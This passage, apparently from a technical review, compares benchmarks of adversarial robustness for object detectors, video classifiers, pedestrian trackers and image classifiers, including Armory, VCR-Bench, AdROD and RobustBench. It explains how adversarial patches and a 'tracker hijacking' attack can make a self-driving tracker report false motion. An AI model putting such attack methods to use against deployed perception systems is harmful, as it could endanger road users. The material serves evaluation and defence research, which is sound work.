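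REAP also tests whether simpler simulations are reliable. The usual method pastes a drawing of a sign, with a patch on it, onto a random background. With this method, the smallest patch succeeded against 73.1% of the signs that the ordinary Faster R-CNN had initially detected, compared with 39.2% on the photographs, with signs grouped into 11 classes. The simpler test also failed to predict which signs would be easiest to attack. Lighting mattered more than viewing angle, and leaving out the lighting adjustment lowered mAP under attack by a further 15 to 17 points for two of the detectors.

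Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026), in *ALLUDE*, raise a similar objection to green screens. Small errors in locating the screen's corners can change the patch from one frame to the next, and a patch added afterwards doesn't respond properly to light. They argue that these flaws make attacks look too strong and defences too weak. The corner errors mainly affect video, so they matter less for Armory's still images. Armory corrects the patch's colours, but its green-screen results could still overstate the damage a printed patch would do.

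ALLUDE instead renders the patch within the scene and offers 5,400 combinations of scene, weather, camera path, attack method and detector. Its developers sampled 100 of them and also found that three published attacks became weaker in varied weather and when the camera moved. Nesti's team had found that weather made little difference, but had left out night, fog and heavy rain.

### Comparisons of patch defences in 2025 and 2026

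None of these benchmarks compares many defences. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) test 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images with patches from 13 attacks. The task is to detect people. Without a defence, the mean average precision (AP) across detectors and hiding attacks is 30.7%. The best three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, all raise it to about 76%. Their worst results are 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9% respectively, so NutNet is the safest choice. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

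NAPGuard is the most accurate at finding patches. NutNet is only average at this, but attacks succeed least often against it. A defence can disrupt a patch without outlining it perfectly, and one that covers the patch may also cover the person wearing it. In a test with printed patches, PAD covered the wearer too, and several defences with lower digital scores outperformed it.

Zheng and colleagues call their main setting white-box, but they computed the patches on undefended detectors, which is grey-box in Armory's terms. In separate adaptive tests, SAC, which finds and removes patches, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. The team attributes PAD's result to its large, complex model, which makes useful gradients difficult to compute. That could simply be gradient masking, so a gradient-free attack would be a useful further test.

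*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a randomised defence for self-driving cars. For each frame, it generates up to ten slightly different detectors, shuffles the pixels differently for each, and combines their results. A patch that fools one detector may not fool the others. The threat model covers missed, mislabelled and badly located objects, but excludes appearing attacks.

In digital tests on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars, AdROD has the lowest or second-lowest attack success rate in every case. For the main stop-sign attack, the rate is 0.728 without a defence, 0.751 with JPEG and 0.195 with AdROD. Adversarial training on stop signs does about as well against that attack, at 0.190, but against one of the car attacks its rate is 0.614, compared with 0.247 for AdROD. On benign inputs, AdROD reduces mAP only slightly, from 0.562 to 0.541, but the continuous version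 takes about 13 times as long as the plain detector. A second version runs the extra detectors only after a tracked object suddenly disappears.

Wu's team also drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. Between eight and four metres away, the undefended detector failed every time. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames against the continuous version of AdROD and 5.8% against the second version. In a third party's test with a vehicle at 20 km/h, the corresponding rates for one patch were 31.0% and 34.5%, compared with 75.9% without a defence. AdROD still helped considerably in that test, but much less than in the team's own road test.

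The results for adaptive attacks are less convincing. An attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate from 0.195 to at most 0.257. An attacker who optimised the patch against ten generated detectors, the number the defence uses, succeeded less often than one who ignored the defence. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence makes optimisation difficult. But when a better-informed attack does worse, the attack itself may be weak, so 0.257 may understate the risk.

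Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, compare models instead of defences. They digitally place a patch on a person's body to attack six detectors and five vision-language models that locate objects in response to a written prompt. They first cover the same area with a plain grey square, and count an attack only if the model could still locate the person behind it. This excludes failures caused by the covering alone.

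The attack succeeds in 18% to 78% of cases against the detectors and 9% to 58% against the vision-language models, so neither family is reliably safer. The families differ more in how they fail. YOLO11s, a conventional detector, usually returns no box at all, while the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B nearly always returns a box in the wrong place. A misplaced box may be more dangerous than a missing one, because the rest of the system receives what looks like a normal answer.

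### Whether the figures can be set side by side

The two large defence comparisons share four defences: LGS, SAC, Jedi and ObjectSeeker. Jedi looks for patches by their unusually high randomness. The table leaves out ObjectSeeker because Zheng's team tested it only separately, on two detectors and against one attack. A better defence has a higher AP in Zheng's results and a lower attack success rate in Wu's.

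| Defence | Zheng: people, mean AP (worst) | Wu: stop sign, main attack | Wu: person, square patch | Wu: car, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 0.728 | 0.587 | 0.913 |
| LGS | 71.6% (29.6%) | 0.521 | 0.298 | 0.648 |
| SAC | 60.9% (20.6%) | 0.728 | 0.124 | 0.644 |
| Jedi | 58.9% (19.0%) | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.882 |

The numbers aren't comparable because the studies use different detectors, patches, images and metrics, and AP can't be converted into a success rate. Some rankings can still be checked across studies. LGS beats Jedi in Zheng's average and in all ten of Wu's tests, so that result is fairly trustworthy for attackers who ignore the defence. LGS also beats SAC in Zheng's average but loses to it in six of Wu's ten tests. SAC was designed mainly for square, noisy patches, and on stop signs it scores exactly the same as no defence.

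Other recent work overlaps even less. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard on INRIA Person, one of Zheng's two datasets, and like Zheng uses average precision. But its attackers know the defence, so lower scores wouldn't contradict Zheng's main results. *ARMOR* (2026) deals with cars seen from the air and mainly measures the detector's average confidence. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) computes attacks in one CARLA town and tests them in another, which Armory's scenarios don't do.

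Even attack success rates have different denominators. Hingun's team counts only signs that the detector found without a patch, Liang's counts only people the detector found behind the grey square, and Wu's counts frames. Phute's team avoids the rate because in 14 of its 100 sampled configurations the detector missed the object even without an attack. JPEG compression is the only defence that both Armory and Wu's team tested against computed patches. Despite these differences, their results were similar, with compression offering almost no protection and sometimes making the detector worse.

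## Working through video classification and tracking

A video classifier gives one label for a whole video but usually processes only part of it. It samples frames from one or more short clips and combines the results. These steps, which aren't needed to classify a single image, affect robustness scores.

### The choices that video adds

Suppose a model takes 16 frames from a video, using only every fourth frame. At 30 frames a second, its clip covers about two seconds (author's arithmetic), and altering only the skipped frames has no effect. An attacker can target the sampled frames if the software always picks the same ones, but an attack on one frame may miss if it picks at random. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, uses fixed sampling, which makes its results repeatable but also removes a source of uncertainty for the attacker.

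The tester also has to decide how to combine the model's outputs for different clips. *M-PACT*, a software platform for action recognition, lets users set the number of clips and their overlap, and offers several ways of combining the outputs, including averaging. In an invented example, a model gives "archery" 60% and "bowling" 40% on each of two clips from an archery video. The attacker alters only a third clip, which the model scores as 5% archery and 95% bowling. Averaging the scores gives bowling 58% and archery 42%, but a majority vote would still result in archery.

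Another choice is whether the perturbation may change from frame to frame. Someone who edits a video file can alter each frame differently, whereas a printed patch in a street looks the same in every frame apart from angle and lighting. An attacker can also leave most frames unchanged. In *adversarial action recognition*, a tutorial for the attack library ART, altering one frame of a basketball clip makes the model misclassify it.

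The usual limit on each pixel's change, such as 8/255, is the same whether an attack alters one frame or all 16, but the largest permitted change overall is four times as large in Euclidean norm when all 16 are altered (author's arithmetic). Testers should therefore report how many frames the attack may alter as well as the limit for each pixel.

### Compression on UCF101

Armory's baseline model for the UCF101 action videos, MARS, takes only colour frames as input, but it was trained to imitate a network that processes motion. It classifies 92 of 100 unaltered test videos correctly. Video compression, the baseline defence, doesn't reduce this figure.

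The scenario has four kinds of attack. Flicker changes the colour of whole frames over time. The border attack fills the edge of the picture with a pattern, and Masked PGD computes a patch. Frame saliency estimates which frames most affect the model's output. Its iterative version alters them one after another until the model makes a mistake, while its one-shot version alters them all at once.

In the table, each cell gives the accuracy without a defence and then with compression.

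| Attack | Weakest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker (low, medium, high visibility) | 51% / 44% | 39% / 40% | 37% / 38% |
| Border (10%, 15%, 20% of the frame) | 0% / 3% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Masked PGD (10%, 15%, 20% of the frame) | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Frame saliency, iterative (0.004, 0.008, 0.015) | 0% / 81% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 23% |
| Frame saliency, one-shot (0.004, 0.008, 0.015) | 0% / 79% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 21% |

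A team that tested compression only against the weakest iterative frame-saliency attack would report that compression restores 88% of the lost accuracy (author's arithmetic). If the team had used the smallest Masked PGD patch instead, it would have measured 1% accuracy and concluded that the defence was useless.

The budget matters nearly as much as the type of attack. The three frame-saliency limits are roughly 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 (author's arithmetic), and accuracy with compression falls from 81% at the smallest to 23% at the largest. The undefended model scores zero at all three, so its results don't reflect the increase in attack strength.

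Armory also reports how often the correct action is among the model's five highest-ranked answers. At the smallest limit and without compression, this happens 96% of the time under the iterative attack but only 26% under the one-shot attack. The iterative attack stops at the first error, so it usually pushes the right answer just below the top. Compression restores about the same accuracy against both versions, although such marginal errors might be expected to be easier to undo. The protection therefore probably depends on how small the pixel changes are, not on the attack stopping early. The five-answer score also matters in practice, because a moderation system that flags a video if any of the top five labels is forbidden would still catch most videos altered by the iterative attack.

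Armory labels the defended results for the overhead images as grey-box, but it doesn't specify whether the attacks on UCF101 accounted for compression. If they didn't, the 81% applies only to an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

If the border attack covers 10% of a 112 by 112 pixel frame, the size used in Armory's ready-made set of attacked videos, the border is only about three pixels wide (author's arithmetic). That set contains five videos for each of the 101 classes. It uses universal perturbations, whereas the UCF101 scenario lets the attacker compute a new perturbation for each video, so results on the set don't belong in the same table as results from the scenario.

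Flicker does less damage than the other attacks, and compression doesn't help against it. A colour shift across a whole frame is probably coarse enough to survive compression, as a patch is. The drop from 51% to 44% at low visibility could be chance, since there were only 100 videos.

### VCR-Bench: many models under the same attacks

Armory has only one baseline model for UCF101, so its results can't show whether other video networks resist attacks better. VCR-Bench, from researchers in Moscow, includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Its main experiments use a fixed random selection of 100 videos from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of human actions. White-box attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255 and run for 20 steps, while black-box attacks may run for 200.

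Plinskiy and colleagues calculate attack success rate over the videos that the model classified correctly before the attack. Their summary lists 19 models, with scores averaged over attacks. The table shows eight of these models.

| Model | Benign accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy | Mean attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% | 12.53 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% | 12.69 |
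| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% | 18.86 |
| Video Swin | 74.77% | 62.03% | 28.39% | 13.52 |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% | 16.22 |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% | 14.72 |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% | 15.21 |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% | 15.66 |

UniFormerV2 has the highest benign accuracy of all 19 models, but attacks succeed against it more often than against most of the others. TAdaFormer has the lowest attack success rate and by far the highest robust accuracy. TSM has the second-lowest success rate, but it misclassifies so many unaltered videos that its robust accuracy is no better than VideoMAEv2's. VideoMAEv2 is the better choice of the two because it is 21 points more accurate on unaltered videos (author's arithmetic).

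Plinskiy's team suggests that robustness depends mainly on how a model combines evidence over time, and that TAdaFormer benefits from adapting this process to the video. The data only weakly support this explanation. TANet's temporal module also adapts to its input, yet its attack success rate is 67.03%, and TSN, an older and simpler design, does better than most of the newer ones. The models also differ in size, training data and input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one component. *Deep Analysis of CNN-Based Spatio-Temporal Representations for Action Recognition* (2021) raises the same objection to comparisons of ordinary accuracy, which often overlook differences in the underlying network and the number of frames.

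TAdaFormer's lead may also partly reflect attacks that were stopped too early. Attacks on it ran for an average of 18.86 steps, close to the limit of 20, compared with 12.53 for UniFormerV2. Many attacks on TAdaFormer probably ran out of steps, and some might have succeeded with a limit of 100. The team warns that a good result may come from an attack that hasn't been optimised enough, and a longer run would test whether that happened here.

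These scores are averages over attacks, so they overstate robustness against an attacker who can choose the method. Without a defence, each of the seven attacks in the team's defence comparison succeeds either about 90% or about 10% of the time. I-FGSM, which repeats the single-step FGSM attack in smaller steps, leaves only 5.2% robust accuracy across the models.

Two details of the summary are unclear. It describes the attacks as targeted, but each model's robust accuracy equals, apart from rounding, its benign accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed (author's arithmetic). Some targeted attacks should miss the chosen class but still cause an error, which would make robust accuracy lower than that product. The team may have counted every error as a successful attack or calculated robust accuracy from the success rate. Also, one run on 100 videos would give a whole-number percentage,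 but the benign scores aren't whole numbers, so they probably varied between the runs that the team averaged.

### Six defences, seven attacks

Plinskiy and colleagues report results for six simple defences, aggregated across the models. MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM, and AMI-FGSM is another variant. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The Korhonen and Zhang attacks come from research on fooling software that rates picture quality. One Zhang version measures visible change with DISTS and the other with LPIPS. Each cell gives robust accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

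| Attack | No defence | Crop and resize | Flip | Gaussian blur | Rotate | Shuffle frames | Temporal median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.2 / 93.0 | 9.2 / 87.5 | 5.5 / 92.6 | 5.2 / 92.5 | 14.0 / 79.4 | 5.3 / 92.8 | 3.8 / 94.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 7.8 / 89.5 | 16.1 / 78.1 | 8.5 / 88.5 | 9.5 / 86.0 | 22.5 / 67.5 | 8.8 / 88.0 | 4.8 / 93.1 |
| AMI-FGSM | 8.0 / 89.2 | 15.0 / 79.7 | 8.3 / 88.8 | 9.6 / 85.9 | 23.3 / 66.7 | 9.1 / 87.8 | 5.0 / 93.0 |
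| Korhonen | 9.2 / 87.5 | 56.0 / 24.5 | 10.9 / 85.2 | 34.7 / 49.1 | 58.0 / 16.8 | 24.9 / 66.3 | 8.7 / 87.8 |
| StAdv | 67.0 / 9.6 | 71.4 / 3.9 | 66.6 / 10.1 | 61.8 / 8.6 | 63.5 / 7.7 | 67.2 / 8.8 | 61.8 / 12.3 |
| Zhang, DISTS | 65.0 / 12.6 | 71.0 / 4.0 | 63.5 / 14.3 | 61.1 / 10.0 | 64.2 / 7.6 | 68.7 / 7.1 | 60.5 / 14.0 |
| Zhang, LPIPS | 3.8 / 93.0 | 6.8 / 87.7 | 4.1 / 92.6 | 4.4 / 91.0 | 8.0 / 84.2 | 3.6 / 93.3 | 2.9 / 94.5 |

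Rotation is the best of these defences against the five strong attacks, but it raises accuracy to only 14.0% under I-FGSM, compared with 58.0% under Korhonen's attack. A tester who used only Korhonen's attack would overrate rotation, just as one who used only frame saliency would overrate compression on UCF101. The temporal median, which smooths each pixel over neighbouring frames, lowers robust accuracy under every attack.

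The team measured benign accuracy with each defence but left it out of this comparison. Dividing robust accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives an estimate, assuming that the success rate counts only videos the defended model first classified correctly. Estimated benign accuracy is about 74% without a defence, the same with cropping, flipping or shuffling, 70% with the temporal median, 69% with rotation and 68% with blur (author's arithmetic). The estimates agree closely across six of the seven attacks, which supports the assumption.

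Under StAdv, rotation lowers the attack success rate from 9.6% to 7.7%, but it also lowers robust accuracy from 67.0% to 63.5%. Both can fall because the success rate excludes videos that rotation alone causes the model to misclassify. When the attack is weak, rotation causes more errors than it prevents.

The same calculation gives a benign accuracy of only about 54% for the LPIPS version of Zhang's attack without a defence. The team probably tested it on different models or videos, so its robust accuracies aren't comparable with the others.

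Shuffling the frames barely affects benign accuracy, which suggests that these models recognise many Kinetics actions from objects and settings more than from the order of events. The researchers have since added support for UCF101 and for Something-Something v2, where order matters more because the dataset includes opposite actions such as opening and closing. Shuffling would probably reduce accuracy more on Something-Something v2.

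The software includes JPEG compression, randomised smoothing and two defences that use diffusion models to clean the video, but the published defence results cover none of the four. The seven attacks also exclude the two that the team describes as specific to video. The researchers promise to use adaptive attacks wherever a defence allows them and to label other results "non-adaptive", but none of these results has that label, so it is hard to tell whether each test used an adaptive attack.

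All ten defences in VCR-Bench alter the input, so the benchmark does not cover adversarial training. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (Kinfu and Vidal, 2022) develops three versions of adversarial training, including one that raises the attack budget as training proceeds, and reports better robustness to several kinds of attack on UCF101.

The researchers also acknowledge that the Kinetics results may not apply to other videos, that stronger, longer or adaptive attacks could change the rankings, and that some models, attacks and defences don't work together. They regard their software as a standard framework for testing, not as proof that any classifier is secure.

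### Whether VCR-Bench is the first of its kind

Armory's video classification scenario of July 2021 combined benign tests, attacks and defences under a common protocol. It fixed the dataset and split, supplied a model, and reported accuracy with and without attack, and with and without defence. The code is open source, and the repository contains paired configurations for defended and undefended runs. Plinskiy and colleagues believe their later benchmark, VCR-Bench, is the first open-source one to combine these elements for video classification, but their paper doesn't cite Armory.

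The claim would be fair if limited to scale, since Armory has one baseline model for this task and VCR-Bench has 30. Other large studies cover different subjects. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, tested six models under 90 kinds of disturbance but deliberately left out adversarial ones. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) includes an adversarial classification test, but for language models that accept video. The largest drop it reports is 7.5%, and a few models scored better on attacked videos. These effects may be small more because the attack was weak than because the models were robust.

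### Tracking several pedestrians

Armory's test for tracking several pedestrians has 20 development videos from the CARLA simulator. It measures performance with HOTA, which combines a score for detecting people with a score for keeping each person's identity consistent across frames.

| Attack and defence | Detection | Association | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
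| Adversarial Patch, no defence | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Robust DPatch, no defence | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| No attack, JPEG | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Robust DPatch, JPEG | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Adversarial Patch reduces the detection score by 63% but the association score by only 8% (author's arithmetic). This gives a clue to what goes wrong, because association also suffers when a tracker misses a person in some frames. In an invented example, a perfect tracker follows four pedestrians for eight frames each, and three different attacks all lower its detection score to 0.25:

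- If the patch hides three pedestrians throughout, the association score stays at 1.
- If the patch adds 96 false boxes with identities of their own, the association score also stays at 1.
- If the patch hides each pedestrian in six of the eight frames, the association score falls to 0.25.

Armory's results therefore suggest that the patch hides some people almost completely, adds false boxes, or does both. False boxes are a plausible explanation, since the same type of attack produced dozens of them per image in the street-level detection test. Counts of missed and false boxes would show which of these effects occurred.

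JPEG compression clearly harms tracking here. Under Robust DPatch, HOTA is 0.48 without compression and 0.34 with it. Even with no attack, compression lowers HOTA to 0.42, which is below the undefended tracker's score under attack. The attack also lowers HOTA by a larger percentage with compression (19%) than without it (13%; author's arithmetic).

### Tracking one pedestrian

To track a single pedestrian, Armory uses GOTURN, which predicts the person's position from one frame to the next without a separate object detector. Armory reports that on the 20 test videos, a patch that stays the same in every frame reduces the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes from 0.52 to 0.15.

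Video compression raises the tracker's score under attack to 0.17 but lowers its score without an attack to 0.45. By the author's arithmetic from these figures, compression would improve average performance only if attackers altered more than about 78% of the videos. In an older version of the test, from January 2022, the tracker scored 0.18 under attack with or without compression.

The average overlap also does not show when the tracker fails. In an invented example, a tracker that follows a pedestrian with an overlap of 0.5 for the first 30 of 100 frames and then loses the person scores 0.15, the same as a tracker with an overlap of 0.15 throughout. Plotting the overlap for each frame would distinguish a sudden loss from steady inaccuracy.

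### Why fooling the detector may not fool the tracker

Trackers in self-driving cars are designed to tolerate occasional detector errors. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe a common design that keeps a track for some time after the detector loses the object, and starts a new track only after several consecutive detections. With recommended settings at 30 frames a second, the tracker waits 60 frames before deleting a track and needs six frames to create one.

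An attack that only hides a car must therefore work for 60 frames in a row to be sure of erasing its track. Jia's team calculates that this requires a success rate of over 98%, which no existing attack had reached. But the result also depends on how the failures are distributed. If an attack had an independent 59 in 60 chance of success in each frame, it would have only a 36% chance of succeeding in every frame of a given run of 60 (this report's calculation). Real failures tend to cluster, though, so an attack that works in fewer frames overall could still have a long unbroken run at close range.

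The required rate also depends on the tracker's settings. The team notes that deployed systems usually use shorter limits, and it also tests a tracker that deletes a track after five frames. For that tracker, the same calculation would give a required rate of 80% (author's arithmetic). The claim that hiding attacks seldom affect tracking is therefore much stronger for a tracker with a two-second memory than for one that retains tracks for a sixth of a second.

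Jia and colleagues then show how an attacker can exploit the tracker's memory. Their *tracker hijacking* attack removes the correct box around a car and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the false track continues in the wrong direction for up to two seconds, while the real car may have no track for the six frames needed to start a new one. A parked car could seem to move into the road, or a car ahead could seem to leave it.

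The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time it fooled three. Attacks that only hid the object succeeded in at most 25% of cases. However, the team hand-picked the 20 test clips from a random sample of 100 and altered the video files digitally. The experiment shows that a short attack can mislead this kind of tracker, but not how often a printed patch would do so on a road.

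Armory's results don't contradict this. Its patches stay in the scene throughout the video, so they can disturb the detector for much longer than three frames.

Scoring the detector separately can therefore overstate or understate the effect of an attack. A detector that loses a car for 20 frames scores badly, even though a tracker with a long memory may keep following the car. Misplacing one box in three frames barely lowers the detector's score, but it may cause the tracker to move the car's track off the road. Likewise, a defence that restores most missing boxes but leaves a few shifted ones could improve the detection score and still fail to stop a hijack.

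Jia's team recommends scoring the tracker's output instead. This is better, but an average such as HOTA can stay high despite a short, dangerous error. In a hypothetical example, a tracker follows ten cars perfectly for 300 frames, except that an attacker hijacks one track halfway through. The tracker loses the real car for six frames and then gives it a new identity, while a false track lasts for 60 frames. HOTA is still 0.96 (author's arithmetic), even though the vehicle using the tracker may have braked for a car that wasn't there. For a driving system, testers should also report how often an attack makes the tracker miss a real object in the vehicle's path or report a false one there, and how long the error lasts.

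## Comparing defences on common settings

Testers share scenarios so that any difference between two defences' scores comes from the defences themselves. This requires testing both with the same data, model, attacker and metric. In practice any of these can differ, sometimes in ways that readers can't see from a table of scores.

### What has to stay the same

Defences have to be trained and tested on the same data, since one trained on far more images has an advantage unrelated to its design. The network also has to be the same apart from the defence. When Fox and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, they acknowledged that architecture and training may both have influenced the result. Their test compares whole models, so readers cannot attribute the difference to any one feature of either.

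The attacker is harder to hold fixed, because two defences can face the same attack without facing an equally strong one. Let W be a model's worst-case accuracy within the budget and S the robust accuracy that a tester measures. The attack falls short of the worst case by g = S − W. For defences A and B,

S(A) − S(B) = [W(A) − W(B)] + [g(A) − g(B)]

The tester wants to know the first bracket but can measure only the sum. For thermometer encoding, for example, the original attack overstated robust accuracy by at least 50 points, enough to turn a 17-point deficit against adversarial training alone into an apparent 33-point lead (author's arithmetic).

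One way to compare defences is to fix only the threat model and attack each defence with whatever methods suit it, but the results then depend on how skilfully each was attacked. The alternative is to run the same attacks on every defence and include only models on which those attacks should work well.

Defences that score the same on one metric can still differ on others. Guo and colleagues used 23 metrics and concluded that some defences with high accuracy under attack are weak on stricter measures, such as how confident the model is in its wrong answers. Suppose two models each misclassify half the attacked images, one with 40% confidence and the other with 99%. A system that sends low-confidence cases to a person would catch many more of the first model's errors.

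The argument also assumes that luck played little part and that neither team tuned its defence on the test images.

### RobustBench

Image classification tests this argument most fully, because researchers have submitted far more defences for it than for any other task. RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The attacker knows the model completely and may change each pixel by up to 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate track for CIFAR-10 limits the Euclidean size of the change to 0.5. RobustBench also has leaderboards that measure average accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, without an attacker.

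A model has to meet three conditions to enter the leaderboard. Its output must respond to small changes in the input, so that the gradient isn't zero. It must give the same answer every time, which excludes defences that use random numbers. It also can't solve an optimisation problem while classifying an image, because calculating a gradient through that process would be very difficult or need a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and intend to relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test for these defences.

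The rules exclude much of what this subject covers. JPEG compression, the usual baseline defence in Armory, probably wouldn't qualify because it rounds its input. AdROD, a defence for self-driving cars, isn't a classifier, and it would fail the second condition anyway because it is randomised.

Developers who want to enter a model in RobustBench have to publish a paper about it and share the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Researchers can also submit results from adaptive attacks, which RobustBench describes as complementary to AutoAttack. These results sometimes barely change a model's score. The leading model in March 2021 had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% after its developers added another attack.

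In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 of the leaderboard's models in July 2026. The table shows the model with the highest robust accuracy in each track.

| Track | Budget | Models | Leader's benign accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 Euclidean | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
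| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that makes the signals inside an already trained network sparser. No model in Bunzel's data is newer than 2024, so these scores may reflect a lull in submissions as much as the limit of what defences can do.

Other papers from 2026 describe the same leaderboard differently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson's team first on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it used an older version. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten models as the top entries of March 2026, but several have robust accuracies of only 63% to 66%. It also gives a WideResNet-28-10 a robust accuracy of 64.58%, which Croce and colleagues list for a much larger WideResNet-106-16 from the same paper. Anyone using that number as a baseline would be comparing a new defence with the wrong network.

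### How much of a lead belongs to the defence

RobustBench holds the test images and the attack fixed but lets entrants choose their network and training data. It therefore ranks complete models, and a reader who wants to compare defences has to look for entries that differ only in the defence.

The list on RobustBench's website from late 2020 allows a rough estimate of how much training methods alone can improve robustness. The leader had 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly 22 points more than the adversarially trained model of 2018, which had 44.04%. The 2018 model used a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra training data. AWP was the best of the later entries with the same network and no extra data, at 56.17%. Better training alone could therefore provide about 12 of the 22 points, while the leader's other 10 came with a larger network, more data and a different training method (author's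 arithmetic).

Two entries in the Euclidean track isolate the effect of extra data better. They come from the same paper and use the same type of network, but one has 80.53% robust accuracy with extra data and the other has 74.50% without it. The leaderboard marks which entries use extra data, so readers can allow for it. By Bunzel's count, just over a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 track use extra data.

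Small leads are even less reliable. In the 2020 list, the models ranked 15th and 16th scored 53.57% and 53.51%, a difference of six images out of 10,000 (author's arithmetic). The higher-ranked model was tested with a budget of about 7.9/255 instead of 8/255, which could easily account for the difference.

Researchers who run their own version of the test face a similar difficulty. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks to save computing time. Its scores, including those for known models, were about 0.5% higher than on the leaderboard. This doesn't harm comparisons within the paper, but a new model scored on this shorter test could rank above several rivals if its score were added to the leaderboard.

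Many robustness papers, according to Bunzel, do not compare the defended network with an undefended one. A paper may report 84% benign accuracy without saying whether the same network would reach 86% or 94% without the defence. Bunzel therefore looked up the accuracy of undefended networks for nearly every model. Where the architecture matched exactly, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 points in the 8/255 track of CIFAR-10, 4.0 in its Euclidean track, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

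These figures are more reliable than Bunzel's averages over all models, because about half of the matches in those averages use a related network as a substitute. On CIFAR-100, including the substitutes raises the average loss to 17.5 points. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, Bunzel reports a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the undefended substitute has 95.34% accuracy (author's arithmetic). He gives exactly the same figure for that substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, so he probably used the CIFAR-10 baseline by mistake.

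The accuracy a defence appears to lose also depends on the source of the baseline. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.0%, while the leaderboard of late 2020 listed a standard model of that type at 94.78%, a difference of more than one percentage point. A laboratory could avoid this discrepancy by training the model itself, both with and without the defence.

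### How a curve can reverse a ranking

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tested 16 models against 15 attacks and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, rather than ranking the models at a single budget. The attacks search for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger change than that budget allows, so one set of measurements produces the whole curve.

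An invented example shows how two curves can cross. Model A classifies every image correctly until the attacker can change each pixel by 0.04, and then misclassifies them all. Model B misclassifies half the images at 0.02 and the other half only at 0.20. With a budget of 0.03, A scores 100% and B scores 50%, but at 0.10 A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

The study found such a crossing between two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES, which explicitly balances benign accuracy against robustness, was more accurate than standard adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both models had been trained for a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Since 0.15 is nearly five times that, the reversal doesn't refute a claim that TRADES is better at 8/255. It matters more to someone who doesn't know how large a perturbation a real attacker would use.

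Changing what the attacker knows can reverse the ranking of defences, even at the same budget. The table gives some of the study's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent. BIM is another name for I-FGSM. NES and NATTACK use the model's output probabilities.

| Model | Benign | FGSM, white-box | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES, queries | NATTACK, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
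| Standard adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 48.6 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| RSE (random noise, averaged predictions) | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| ADP (ensemble trained for diversity) | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

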